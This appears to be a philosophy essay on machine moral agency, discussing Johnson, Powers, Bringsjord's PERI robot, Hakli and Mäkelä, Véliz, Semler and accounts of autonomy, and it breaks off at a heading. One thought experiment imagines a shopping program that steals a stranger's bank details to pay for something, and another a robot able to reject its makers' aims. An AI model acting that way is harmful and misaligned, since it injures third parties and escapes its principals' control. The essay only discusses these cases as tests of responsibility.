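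If a tax adviser never asked a client whether he had children, and he lost an allowance as a result, we would call her careless. If a program fails to ask the same question, we can say that it falls below the standard for tax advisers, which helps us see what to fix, but the carelessness was the designer's. The adviser could also refuse to file a return she knew to be false, and we would blame her if she filed it anyway. Johnson and Powers ask whether acting for a client excuses a surrogate from responsibility. That question makes sense for the adviser because she took on the role and can give it up.

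According to its published summary, the chapter compares computers with human surrogates "to reveal the moral agency of computers", which seems to conflict with Johnson's 2006 paper. Powers (2013) explained in *On the Moral Agency of Computers* that he and Johnson had never claimed that computers are genuine moral agents. The model is therefore best understood as a way to decide what to expect of a program, however the dispute about agency ends.

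Legal scholars now use a similar comparison for AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks for a user. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies the law of agency and the economic theory of what goes wrong when one party acts for another. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that the relationship is ill-defined, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Clients can usually tell whom their lawyer works for. Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law to identify likely problems, but look for solutions in software engineering instead of imposing rules for humans on programs. That seems a sensible use of the comparison, since a threat to sue may make a lawyer more careful but can't do the same to a program.

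### PERI and the globe

Bringsjord offered a simpler argument that robots could never be moral agents. He was replying to the computer scientist Bill Joy's pessimism about the future of robots, and thought we should worry instead about what some people may do with them. His laboratory had a robot called PERI, which could hold on to a globe representing the Earth or drop it. As Sullins describes it, holding the globe stood for doing something good and dropping it for doing something bad. A program written by people determined which PERI did. The programmers could add a random factor so that PERI would surprise them, but then chance would decide the outcome and PERI still wouldn't have chosen freely.

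Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, describes a second experiment, in which PERI did whatever a theorem prover showed to be advisable. A theorem prover is a program that works out what follows logically from a set of statements. People had built the prover too, so on Bringsjord's view PERI was no freer than before.

Bringsjord argues that an action is not free if either a program or chance determines it. The robot adds little to this argument, which would be the same for a program that printed "hold" or "drop" on a screen. Philosophers have long raised the same problem about human beings, whose actions also seem to result from earlier causes, chance or a mixture of the two.

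Sullins replies that culture and upbringing program people too, and concludes that the demand for a strong kind of free will is a red herring. His reply shows that outside causes alone can't disqualify PERI unless they disqualify us too. It doesn't show that PERI resembles us in other ways. A person holding the globe could ask whether she ought to drop it, but PERI's program does nothing like that.

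Simon objects that people are not "programmed" in the way robots are, because parents don't choose every gene their child has, whereas programmers decide everything a robot can do, including whether to add a random factor. Simon also cites twin studies to show that upbringing doesn't fully determine what we are like. If one identical twin is depressed, the other has about a 50 per cent chance of being depressed, compared with about 25 per cent for fraternal twins. These figures don't support free will, since we don't choose our genes any more than our upbringing. The point about parents is more promising, because there may be a moral difference between being designed by someone and merely being shaped by causes.

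### What if the engineers succeed?

Hakli and Mäkelä base their argument in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) on this difference. When critics name something that robots lack, such as emotions or the ability to reflect on their own desires, roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that roboticists have built a robot that is conscious, has emotions, understands moral reasons and can critically examine its own values. They argue that it might still not be responsible for what it does, because engineers gave it these capacities.

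They take their main example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and would defend her way of life just as sincerely. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way. If so, autonomy depends partly on how people came to have their values.

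Mele's explanation is that Beth's new values are compelled. A value is compelled, roughly, if the person can't get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and didn't arrange to be in that position. The brainwashers erased Beth's earlier values, but a robot has no earlier self. Mele deals with this by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values already fixed. The devil overrides no earlier values, but the agent's values are still compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineers do the same to robots.

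Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who grows up with his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uncomfortable, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing shaped him, but he could still reject its values. They doubt that a robot could do this. Even a robot that learns needs an objective to make it act, such as a reward function, which scores its behaviour during learning. People choose the objective and the robot can't discard it, so the objective is compelled, and everything the robot learns depends on it.

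### A designed human being

Suppose a couple pay geneticists and psychologists to give their daughter, Nora, a fierce ambition to succeed. She becomes a surgeon, makes a mistake that kills a patient, and alters the records to protect her career. If Nora could have questioned her ambition, as the soldier's son questioned his love of war, most of us would blame her. We might also blame her parents, but that wouldn't excuse her. If the geneticists and psychologists had made it impossible for her to resist or even question her ambition, we would be much more inclined to excuse her.

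The designers are equally involved in both versions, so their involvement can't explain why we judge Nora differently. Our judgement depends on whether she could have changed. Now suppose that another surgeon, Tom, has the same irresistible ambition because of genes that nobody chose. If we excuse Nora, it seems unfair not to excuse Tom. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a compelled value needn't come from an agent. But then their argument doesn't depend on engineers, and a robot that could revise the values its engineers gave it would escape the objection.

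They could reply that a robot can never revise all of its values, because it needs some objective to start with. But babies also start with things they didn't choose and mostly can't get rid of, such as hunger, a dislike of pain and a liking for company, and these guide what they learn. The soldier's son gave up nearly all his values, but his discomfort at killing must have come from something he already had.

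A better reply may be that people have many conflicting desires and can use some of them to resist others, while a robot with a single objective would have nothing to resist it with. That would distinguish the soldier's son from many learning machines, but engineers could remove the difference by building a robot with several goals that can conflict. Beth's case also seems persuasive partly because the dean took away values she already had. Nora and the robot never had other values to lose, so it is less obvious that anyone has deprived them of autonomy.

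Hakli and Mäkelä say they aim to support a common intuition, and to that extent they succeed. An agent whose deepest values were fixed by someone else, and who can't question them, is a poor target for blame. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* they go further and argue that, if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be even partly responsible as members of a group that includes humans. This is compatible with Johnson's view that the designer, computer and user act together, because she doesn't think taking part in an action makes the computer an agent.

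### Reasons of its own

Powers starts from the same traditional theory of action as Johnson, his former co-author, but unlike Johnson he argues that a future computer could be a moral agent, even without being conscious. He defines a moral agent as something that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. Those reasons are intentional states, such as beliefs, desires and plans, and they must cause what it does.

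Powers gives the example of a killing. If Smith wants Jones dead, knows where he is and hits him with a heavy object, Smith's intentional states explain the death, but they don't if Smith trips and hits Jones by accident. Now suppose a computer has states that represent where Jones is standing, that Jones is to be killed and that it should now use lethal force. Powers thinks we would be tempted to call the computer a moral agent if these states caused it to kill Jones, but not if an electrical surge had set off the weapon.

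The objection from programming is that a computer's states really belong to its programmers. Powers accepts this of some states. A warning on a computer's screen means something only because people gave the words meaning, just as a shovel's handle is "about" the human hand only because a designer shaped it to fit. A moral agent would need internal intentional states, which are its own. Powers compares the computer to a child, who gets genes from her parents and instructions from the people who bring her up, yet comes to have beliefs and desires of her own. He sees no reason in principle why a computer couldn't do the same, since he assumes that human beings are entirely material too.

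The comparison shows that a state can come from outside and still become one's own. It doesn't explain how this happens in a computer, and Powers's other argument doesn't help much. He says he can't think of any evidence we could have that a computer's internal states mean nothing to it. But we also lack direct evidence that a pocket calculator's states mean nothing to it, and that gives us little reason to think they do.

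His definition also seems to include too much. A toddler who bites her brother to get a toy acts from her own desires and hurts a moral patient. Powers agrees that small children are not moral agents because they lack the necessary rational ability, so his definition needs to include it. Elsewhere he says that a computer agent would act on moral reasons and recognise others as beings who matter. That would exclude the toddler, and probably also the computer that killed Jones, since nothing in that story suggests that the computer recognised any reason to spare him.

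Powers is also willing to accept moral agents that aren't moral patients, an arrangement that Floridi and Sanders had dismissed as unrealistic. Johnson's remaining disagreement with him is about freedom. Powers includes an intending to act among the states that make up a reason, but he doesn't require it to arise from the mysterious freedom that separates John from Jack. If human beings are material, as Powers assumes, any freedom they have must come from matter, and showing that a computer couldn't have it would require a further argument.

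### Training in place of written rules

PERI's programmers wrote the instructions that determined whether it held the globe, but a language model's developers don write instructions that determine its answers. They use a training procedure that adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, then train it further to behave as they want. They can't predict how it will answer every moral question, or point to a line of code that explains an answer.

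This weakens Bringsjord's argument and Simon's defence of it. Developers don't choose each setting in a model, just as parents don't choose each of their child's genes. Much of what the model learns comes from people who wrote with no plan to shape a machine, so Sullins's comparison with culture fits the model better than it fitted PERI. But unpredictability alone doesn't make the model free. Johnson could say, as she did of the worm program, that the model learned as people had set it up to learn and that they took a risk by releasing it.

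Hakli and Mäkelä's argument also still holds, but it is harder to apply. They treat a reward function as one of the robot's own desires. In a trained model, the reward may have shaped the settings without becoming something the model aims at, just as evolution favoured people who had children without making everyone want them. To apply the argument, we would have to find out which values, if any, the model got from training and whether it could give them up. The later training is in one way closer to what happened to Beth than to the programming of PERI, because developers change tendencies that the model has already picked up from text. The comparison depends on whether those tendencies were ever the model's own values.

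Developers also have good reasons not to build a machine that meets Hakli and Mäkelä's conditions. Such a machine would have to be able to reject the aims its makers gave it, as the soldier's son rejected his father's. A hospital might want a care robot that can flag a mistaken dosage record, but buying one that could abandon the aim of preventing overdoses would be reckless.

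## Whether moral agency needs consciousness

A robot that could question and reject its makers' aims might still feel nothing. Several philosophers think this lack of feeling would be enough to prevent it from being a moral agent, however well it reasoned. Floridi and Sanders avoided the problem by leaving mental states out of their account of moral agency, but it remains for anyone who thinks a moral agent must act for reasons and be an appropriate target for blame.

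### Two kinds of consciousness

A nurse who touches a hot pan feels pain and learns that the pan is hot. The pain is an example of phenomenal consciousness, which is felt, first-person experience. Her knowledge that the pan is hot is an example of access consciousness, because she can remember it, reason about it and use it to warn the cook. The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction in 1995. A robot with a heat sensor could store the temperature and warn the cook without feeling pain.

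Semler assumes that a moral agent needs access consciousness, so the dispute is about phenomenal consciousness. The broadcasts in LIDA, the model of cognition that Wallach and colleagues used, come close to access consciousness, but we can't tell from them whether LIDA would feel anything.

Some writers use "sentience" for the narrower capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Seeing a square is an experience, but it needn't feel good or bad. A machine could therefore, in principle, be phenomenally conscious without being sentient in this sense.

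### Himma's argument from accountability

For Himma, an agent is something that performs acts. People and dogs are agents, but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent is an agent that is accountable for its behaviour, meaning that moral standards apply to it and others may judge it by them. According to what Himma presents as the standard account, accountability requires two capacities.

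One is the capacity to choose freely. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you uncontrollably angry, you haven't freely chosen what you do next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which Himma divides into four abilities:

1. understanding moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible";
2. grasping basic principles, such as the principle that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it;
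3. identifying the facts that make a rule relevant, such as the fact that a gun is loaded and pointing at someone's head;
4. applying the rules correctly to clear cases, such as setting fire to a person.

Himma admits that neither capacity mentions consciousness, but argues that both presuppose it. He adds that it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. His argument leaves open the possibility of artificial moral agents, but only if a computer could be conscious.

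The drug example does little to connect freedom with feeling, because the victim feels more anger than usual but lacks control. The four abilities also look like abilities to classify and reason, and language models can already do much of what the third and fourth require. The argument therefore depends largely on pride and shame.

Blame does more than make people feel bad. A hospital that reprimands a nurse for a wrong dose also wants her to explain the error and change how she works, and it wants to acknowledge that the patient was owed better care. A nurse who felt no shame could still do what the hospital asked. Himma could rightly reply that she has to understand the reprimand, but he would then need to show that understanding it requires feeling.

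### The organic view

Torrance examines a broader position, the organic view, on which full moral status belongs only to sentient living beings. His paper of 2008 expands one from 2005, in which he called it the "Robust" view. Torrance, in *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, set out four claims:

1. There is a crucial difference between organisms and "mere" machines.
2. Only organisms can have moral status in their own right.
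3. Only beings that can feel are genuine subjects of moral concern or moral appraisal.
4. Only biological organisms can feel.

According to the third claim, only a moral patient can be a moral agent. Torrance connects the two through "empathic rationality", a kind of reasoning that moral agents need and only sentient beings could exercise. The fourth claim is independent of the third. Someone could agree with Himma that moral agents must be conscious and still think that a computer might become conscious.

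To support the fourth claim, Torrance draws on the theory of autopoiesis, or self-creation. A living cell exchanges material with its surroundings and maintains its own boundary. In recent versions of the theory, this activity gives the cell purposes of its own. Food is good for a bacterium whatever anyone thinks, whereas a flat battery is bad for a care robot only because somebody wants the robot to work. The view doesn't exclude every artificial being, but Torrance says that one that really maintained itself in this way would no longer clearly be a machine.

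The theory may explain how something can have interests, but it doesn't explain what makes something a moral agent. A bacterium maintains itself but isn't a moral agent. Self-maintenance could still be necessary for moral agency, but to show this, one would have to argue that only a being with a stake in its own survival can take account of anyone else's.

Torrance also gives two cases that challenge the organic view. In one, the owners of a ski resort let a computer decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. In the other, a program that shops for a client steals a stranger's bank details to pay for something. We may be inclined to hold these programs accountable in a way we wouldn't hold a faulty cable car, although none of the three has any welfare. A supporter of the organic view can say that we are only speaking loosely, as we do when we accuse a washing machine of spite. The ski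 program, unlike the cable car, makes a decision, but that alone doesn't show that it understands why skiers' lives matter.

Torrance never fully endorsed the organic view. In 2005 he left its truth open, and in 2008 he wrote that it "may not be correct" but that machine ethics should take it seriously. A year later, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, he said that the restrictive view might be misguided. He proposed a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral expectations about how robots and people treat each other, which we would need even if robots could never have genuine responsibilities. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, describes him as favourably disposed to the organic view without explicitly endorsing it, which seems fair. Torrance (2014), in *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, tied moral status, and especially being a moral patient, to the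 capacity for conscious satisfaction or suffering. This position doesn't by itself require a living body.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, but it would feel neither guilt nor joy. She thinks that algorithms already resemble zombies in some of their tasks, such as choosing whom to hire. Her main argument runs roughly as follows:

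1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons.
2. Something is a moral reason for an agent only if the agent cares about it.
3. A being that can't feel can't care about anything.
4. Therefore, a being that can't feel can't be a moral agent.

Suppose a robot sees a man struggling with his shopping and offers to carry it. For Véliz, the man's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve him and no idea how aching arms feel. She doubts that even a zombie responds to a woman's reasons when it steps off her foot after she says it hurts. To be moral agents, we need some experience of pleasure and pain so that we know what we are doing to others, but we needn't have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

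Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. For something without feelings, she says, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She therefore rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents. In her view, only a sentient being could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them.

Some of Véliz's examples are programs that lack more than feeling. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such a program can't consider whether it is right to prey on vulnerable people, but it can't reason about ethics at all, so the example doesn't show that it fails because it lacks feeling. Véliz also says that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only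 program it. That was true of most software in 2021, but a current language model will often change its advice when a user points out something it has overlooked. Véliz could answer that the model still doesn't care about what the user said, but that answer relies heavily on her second and third premises.

She also argues that morality is too complicated to write down as rules. A programmer who wanted a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but another case would soon need one. This is a good objection to robots that follow lists of rules. Semler answers that a similar argument is about how people program machines, since an agent without consciousness needn't follow a rulebook.

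### Semler's robot

Semler imagines that computer scientists recruit philosophers to help build a robot that is a moral agent. The team can give it any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She argues that the team could succeed, at least in principle. Her standard for moral agency is higher than Floridi and Sanders's, since the robot must be able to act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She considers four capacities that such a robot would need.

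Semler accepts the standard theory of action, on which beliefs, desires and intentions cause actions, but argues that these states needn't feel like anything. You can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack your passport because of it, without any accompanying experience. A teacher's desire for a marker to write on the whiteboard may consist only in a tendency to look for one. An intention can be a plan, which might even count as Johnson's "intending to act", though not as one that arises from freedom.

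Believers and teachers are conscious in general, even when a particular belief or desire doesn't feel like anything. The examples therefore can't prove that something with no experiences could have beliefs. Semler's better argument is that the most popular theories explain belief by what it represents, how it makes us behave or how it interacts with other states, all without referring to feeling.

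**Moral concepts.** Semler takes having a concept to mean being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to tell moral rules from mere conventions. The hardest case for her is the concept of pain, since a being that had never felt pain would surely miss something. She replies that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when we think about other people's pain. A robot could know that people want pain to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is bad, which would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

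The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She could say a tomato is red but would not grasp the connection between colours and moods. Semler replies that it is too strict to say she lacks the concept of red, and that she could learn which colours make people calm or angry.

Semler divides responsiveness to reasons into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. To respond to reasons, he must notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as counting against the short route, and be able to change his decision because of it. He would also have to decide differently if the facts were different. Semler sees no step here that requires feeling. People often feel the pull of a reason, but they also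 make moral decisions when they feel little or when their feelings favor the wrong choice.

Someone could follow a moral rulebook without understanding it, so Semler also requires moral understanding, described using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong, find the reasons when given that conclusion, and do both in similar cases.

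Critics object that understanding another person's suffering takes empathy. Semler replies that we can represent what someone feels without sharing the feeling. Ordinary sadness doesn't enable us to understand depression, and we can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus with no idea what it is like to be one.

These examples still involve people who know from experience what suffering is like. We can't imagine an octopus's pain, but we may grasp that it matters because we have been in pain ourselves. Véliz requires only this minimal experience. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, since no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt pain would help someone understand morality more broadly.

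One answer is that we learn how bad pain is by feeling it. A child who has never had toothache may agree that it is bad and still not see why anyone would pay a dentist to stop it. But the child could learn this from what people give up to avoid toothache, so experience may be the usual way to learn it but not the only way.

### Motivation and dilution

Even a robot with all four capacities might have no motive to do what it knew to be right. People often help others because it feels good, or because they would feel guilty otherwise. But Semler points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. If some people do the right thing because it is right, or for someone else's sake, pleasure isn't the only possible moral motive. A robot could want others to be well off, in the sense of "want" that applies to the teacher and the marker. It might have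 fewer selfish desires than we do, since satisfying them would bring it no pleasure.

This answers the claim that all motivation aims at pleasure, but Véliz doesn't need that claim. She makes the Humean claim that desire itself involves feeling. A nurse can want to help a patient for the patient's sake, with no thought of her own pleasure, and the desire may still be partly a feeling. Semler therefore has to rely on her earlier account of desire, which identifies it by what it does.

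The other objection is that Semler has diluted the concept of a moral agent, so her robot is not truly one. She answers that the robot fits her definition, since it acts intentionally, has beliefs about right and wrong, and does things because they are right. If a critic says that only conscious intentional actions count, much of what people do without conscious thought might not count either. That reply works less well against someone who requires only that the agent be conscious in general.

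Semler accepts that her argument won't convince people who think that responsibility consists partly in the emotions we feel towards one another. She says it can be read as showing either that her robot is a moral agent or, more weakly, that defenders of the consciousness requirement need a better argument. The weaker conclusion seems secure, but the stronger one depends on her account of what it is to care about something.

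### What it takes to care

The two sides disagree over the premise that a being without feelings can't care about anything. Véliz accepts it, so she thinks information about a patient's pain could never be a moral reason for a robot. Semler thinks a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and that an agent only has to recognise it as a reason and be guided by it.

"Caring" can mean giving something weight when deciding what to do. A nurse cares about a patient in this sense if she checks on him, gives up her break when he needs help and keeps trying until he is comfortable. Caring can also mean being emotionally involved, so that the patient's pain distresses her. A robot without consciousness could care in the first sense but not the second.

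Moral action seems to depend mainly on concern for the other person, rather than on what the agent feels. If a nurse is too exhausted to feel anything but stays because the patient needs her, we don't think less of her. We might think less of a nurse who stayed only to relieve her own distress. Véliz could reply that the exhausted nurse has felt compassion before and that her sense of duty grew out of it. That may be how she came to care, but it doesn't show that the same concern couldn't arise another way.

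### A company, a psychopath and a zombie

The example of companies doesn't settle whether moral agency requires consciousness. Some philosophers hold that companies are moral agents in their own right, and we would blame a drug company for hiding evidence that its tablets cause strokes, although we don't think the company feels ashamed. This seems to count against requiring consciousness. But a company contains conscious people, and a fine or a scandal affects it partly because its directors feel fear and shame. Semler recognises this and doesn't rest her argument on companies. If software replaced all the directors and staff and we still blamed the company, we couldn't be relying on the feelings of anyone inside it, but many of us would start looking for the people who set it up.

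A psychopath can explain why an act is wrong but feels no remorse and no sympathy for the victim. Véliz agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that psychopaths are not full moral agents. Since they can feel pain, she says that sentience is not enough for moral agency, though it is necessary, and that a moral agent may also need emotions such as compassion and guilt. She also cites evidence that callous people tend to tolerate more pain. Semler replies that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who understand morality and ignore it. If they are not moral agents, that may be because they govern their own behaviour poorly.

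Psychopaths create a problem for Himma's argument if it requires moral agents to be capable of shame in particular. If a psychopath carefully plans a murder, knowing that it is wrong, it would be odd to say that his inability to feel shame makes it irrational to condemn him. But Himma mentions shame only as an example, and could say that the murderer's fear of prison is enough. Since psychopaths do have some feelings, they can't show whether someone who felt nothing at all could be a moral agent.

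A direct test is the case of a zombie nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug, realises her mistake and alters the records to keep her job. When a colleague finds out, she admits that this was wrong, explains why and offers to compensate the patient. Semler sees no good reason to deny that such a creature is responsible, whereas Véliz thinks it could have neither good will nor ill will.

It would make sense to demand an explanation from the zombie and to stop trusting her. She understood what she owed the patient, as far as anyone could tell from her reasoning, and put her job first. But we couldn't make her suffer for it. This suggests that Himma's point about pride and shame limits how we can punish an agent more than what can be an agent. Someone who thinks that blame is essentially a claim that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer will disagree. And even if the zombie is a moral agent, it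 doesn't follow that any machine is one, because we have imagined her with every ability of a human nurse.

### What evidence about machines could show

Researchers could test a machine for most of the abilities on Semler's list. They could check whether it treats hitting a classmate differently from wearing pyjamas to school, and whether it can explain the difference in cases it hasn't seen before. They could change one morally relevant fact, such as whether one of two people had stolen from the other, and see whether the machine divides money between them differently. They could also change something irrelevant, such as the wording of a question, which was enough to reverse some of the advice in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's study.

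Such tests would not show whether a machine feels anything. A language model trained on human writing could describe toothache convincingly whether or not it had experiences, so its reports are weak evidence. Véliz concedes that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, but says the same of rocks and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient. She suspects that feeling may need a body like ours, with a heart that beats faster in excitement. Tollon would drop any requirement of inner states because we can't verify them even in other people. But our inability to verify inner states doesn't make them irrelevant, and the same is true of intentions.

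Learning more about how a machine works might help less than one would hope. Wasserziehr (2025) observes in *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate* that ethical theories about sentient beings presuppose experiences that feel good or bad, while recent speculation about conscious machines has mostly concerned their cognitive architecture. Discovering that a machine shares information internally as our brains do might persuade some people that it is conscious, but it wouldn't show that anything could hurt the machine, which is what Véliz would want to know.

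If Himma is right, we can't call any machine a moral agent until we have reason to think it is conscious, but on Semler's view we could recognise one without settling that question. No experiment on a machine could show which of them is right, because they could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about what responsibility requires.

A machine could also be a moral agent and still be the wrong choice for a job. Semler, in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that we have grounds for reserving certain decisions for human beings, because an artificial agent without consciousness would lack feeling and have a different moral status. Someone can therefore object to a robot judge passing sentence without denying that the robot is a moral agent, but they have to explain why sentencing requires a judge who can feel.

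## How much autonomy calls for moral evaluation

A machine that nobody could blame may still do a great deal of harm, especially if nobody is there to stop it. Several writers around 2008 took the growing autonomy of machines as a reason to give them ethics, and some also took it as a step towards moral agency. This merges three questions that have different answers:

1. When do people need to assess a machine's behaviour morally?
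2. When does a machine need ethical considerations built into it?
3. When can people judge the machine itself?

We need to assess what a machine does as soon as it can help or harm someone, even if it has no autonomy, like Johnson's landmine. A machine needs ethical considerations built in once it will decide something that matters to people without a person there to make the decision. The painkiller robot reached that point when somebody put it in charge of the drawer, and its designers responded with the fixed waiting time. We could judge the machine itself, and not just its design, only if it had whatever makes an agent open to judgement, whether that is freedom, consciousness or an understanding of moral reasons. The robot has none of these, and running for longer without supervision wouldn't give it any.

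### Four meanings of autonomy

People easily merge these questions because they use the word "autonomy" in answering all of them. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, defined a machine's autonomy as its capacity, once activated, to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. Arkin meant much the same thing when he wrote about robots that could use force without a person directing each shot. Immanuel Kant, in contrast, connected autonomy with morality. He held that we should act only on a rule that we could will as a law for everyone, and that in doing so we obey a law we give ourselves.

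| Who uses the word | What makes something autonomous | Is a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous? | Is that enough for moral agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | It can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it | Yes, if we observe its internal changes | No, it must also interact, adapt and be able to cause good or evil |
| Sullins | No other agent or user directly controls it | Yes | No, it must also seem to have intentions and a duty |
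| Arkin; Lin and colleagues | It works without external control after someone starts it | Yes, within a home | No, this sense leaves moral responsibility aside |
| The Kantian tradition | It can govern itself by principles that it recognises as binding on everyone | No | Yes |

A Kantian can accept that autonomous beings sometimes behave badly. We can blame a thief because he could have acted on a better principle. A machine could become ever more autonomous in the other senses without acquiring this capacity.

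The same gap appears in recent work on defence. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that, roughly, we are responsible for what we do if it comes from a process that is our own and responds to reasons. Battaglia draws two conditions from this theory and argues that only persons can properly satisfy them.

Lin and colleagues notice that, on a strict reading of their own definition, every robot is under external control because its program comes from outside it. They therefore don't count control by programmers and designers, and they allow that an autonomous robot's actions may be completely predetermined. This is reasonable in a report that explicitly sets aside free will and moral responsibility, but nobody can use autonomy in this sense to answer Bringsjord's objection that PERI's programmers had determined what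 it did.

Lin and colleagues also rejected a rival measure, which they attribute to Patrick Hew, based on how long a machine runs before it checks with a person. By that measure an armed landmine has infinite autonomy, because it never does. They reply that questions of ethics and risk arise from a system's ability to make choices that people did not foresee or want, and that calling a landmine or a toaster autonomous is incoherent. They are right that the mine makes no choices, but it can stay dangerous for years without anyone in control. The measure therefore helps people judge how carefully to assess a machine before leaving it unattended, but not whether the machine is an agent.

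### Two scales

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. Machines with operational morality are low on both, full moral agents are high on both, and those with functional morality fall in a wide range in between. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen says these distinctions are not sharp.

In operational morality, designers make the moral decisions in advance. The machine works in a fairly closed environment with few options, so designers can list the situations it will meet and specify what it should do in each. Yale Scientific, a student magazine that interviewed Wallach, gives the example of a robot carer whose patient refuses to take her medicine. The designers can anticipate this and program a response. The painkiller robot is another example.

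A machine with functional morality has to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and choose among its options based on them. Allen counts people's emotional reactions among these features. If a robot makes someone angry or sad, it should reconsider what it did, although it shouldn't always give way. A care robot with this ability might treat the old woman's distress as a reason to ask whether she had swallowed the last tablet, or to call a nurse. Allen chose the word "functional" mainly to acknowledge that such abilities may fall short of human moral agency. He thinks it is an open question whether there is any limit to what machines can do.

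A machine can also have high autonomy but low ethical sensitivity, or the reverse. Wallach and Allen credit an aeroplane's autopilot with some functional morality because it does so much by itself, despite its low sensitivity. MedEthEx is nearly the reverse, since it weighs duties to a patient but can only give advice.

The sensitivity scale doesn't clearly separate sensitivity to inputs from sensitivity to ethical considerations. Yale Scientific describes the scale as showing which inputs a technology can use to make decisions, and describes a thermostat as sensitive to temperature. But a thermostat would heat an empty house just as readily as a room with a shivering child. A better sensor would make it more accurate but no more sensitive to ethical considerations. For that, it would have to respond to the cold as something bad for the child.

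### Why designers can't decide everything in advance

Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, presents moral judgement in machines as an extension of engineers' concern with safety. As machines gain autonomy, they operate in more settings and have more options, until nobody can plan for every situation in advance. The machines then have to assess moral considerations themselves. Lin and colleagues add that people may use a robot in settings it was not designed for.

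If ten yes-or-no facts could affect whether a robot should open the medicine drawer, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. With twenty such facts, there are more than a million. Designers can cope with large numbers if one rule covers thousands of combinations, but it is harder to cope with a fact that nobody thought to list, such as a tablet under the bed.

Ethical sensitivity may not help with that fact either. A robot that cared only about the old woman's welfare would still keep the drawer shut to prevent an overdose, unless it had a reason to doubt the record. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about Asimov's law against harming people. A robot could unknowingly break it by serving someone contaminated water, and a criminal could divide a bombing among several robots so that none recognised the harm. So machines in unfamiliar situations need knowledge of the world as well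 as ethics.

The argument also leaves open the option of giving machines less autonomy. Wallach accepts this and writes that we must either build moral decision-making into autonomous systems or stop extending them to an ever wider range of activities. Allen and colleagues likewise say that if there are clear limits to the moral machines people can build, we should rely more on human intervention. They ask whether a machine would be autonomous enough if it handed control to a person whenever every option seemed harmful. Even if it weren't, a patient would have little reason to object, provided the person actually took over.

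The machine needs some way to detect when to call a human. Wallach worried that a system might not recognise that it was in a morally significant situation. But a crude trigger would often be enough. The painkiller robot could ring a nurse whenever a patient asked twice for the same medicine, without any understanding of why it mattered. Human help is less useful when there is no time to wait for it, as on an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air the way a driverless train can usually stop on its track.

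Giving a machine moral judgement also has a drawback. In *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, Gomila and Amengual (2012) observe that predictability and reliability conflict with autonomy, which involves flexibility in new situations. A care robot that can open the drawer early for a good reason may sometimes do so for a bad one. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how often the fixed rule fails and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Wallach and Allen show that fixed rules will sometimes fail, but not that a machine's own judgement will fail less often.

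Autonomy can also grow without any change to the machine. Wallach (2007) points out that doctors may hesitate to overrule a program's ethical advice if lawyers could later read the record of what it recommended. A hospital might officially leave every decision to its doctors, but the doctors might almost always follow the program's advice. MedEthEx would then be deciding cases that its designers had expected a doctor to consider. If autonomy depends on who makes the decision in practice, we can't judge how autonomous a machine is by examining the machine alone.

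### Five machines on the scales

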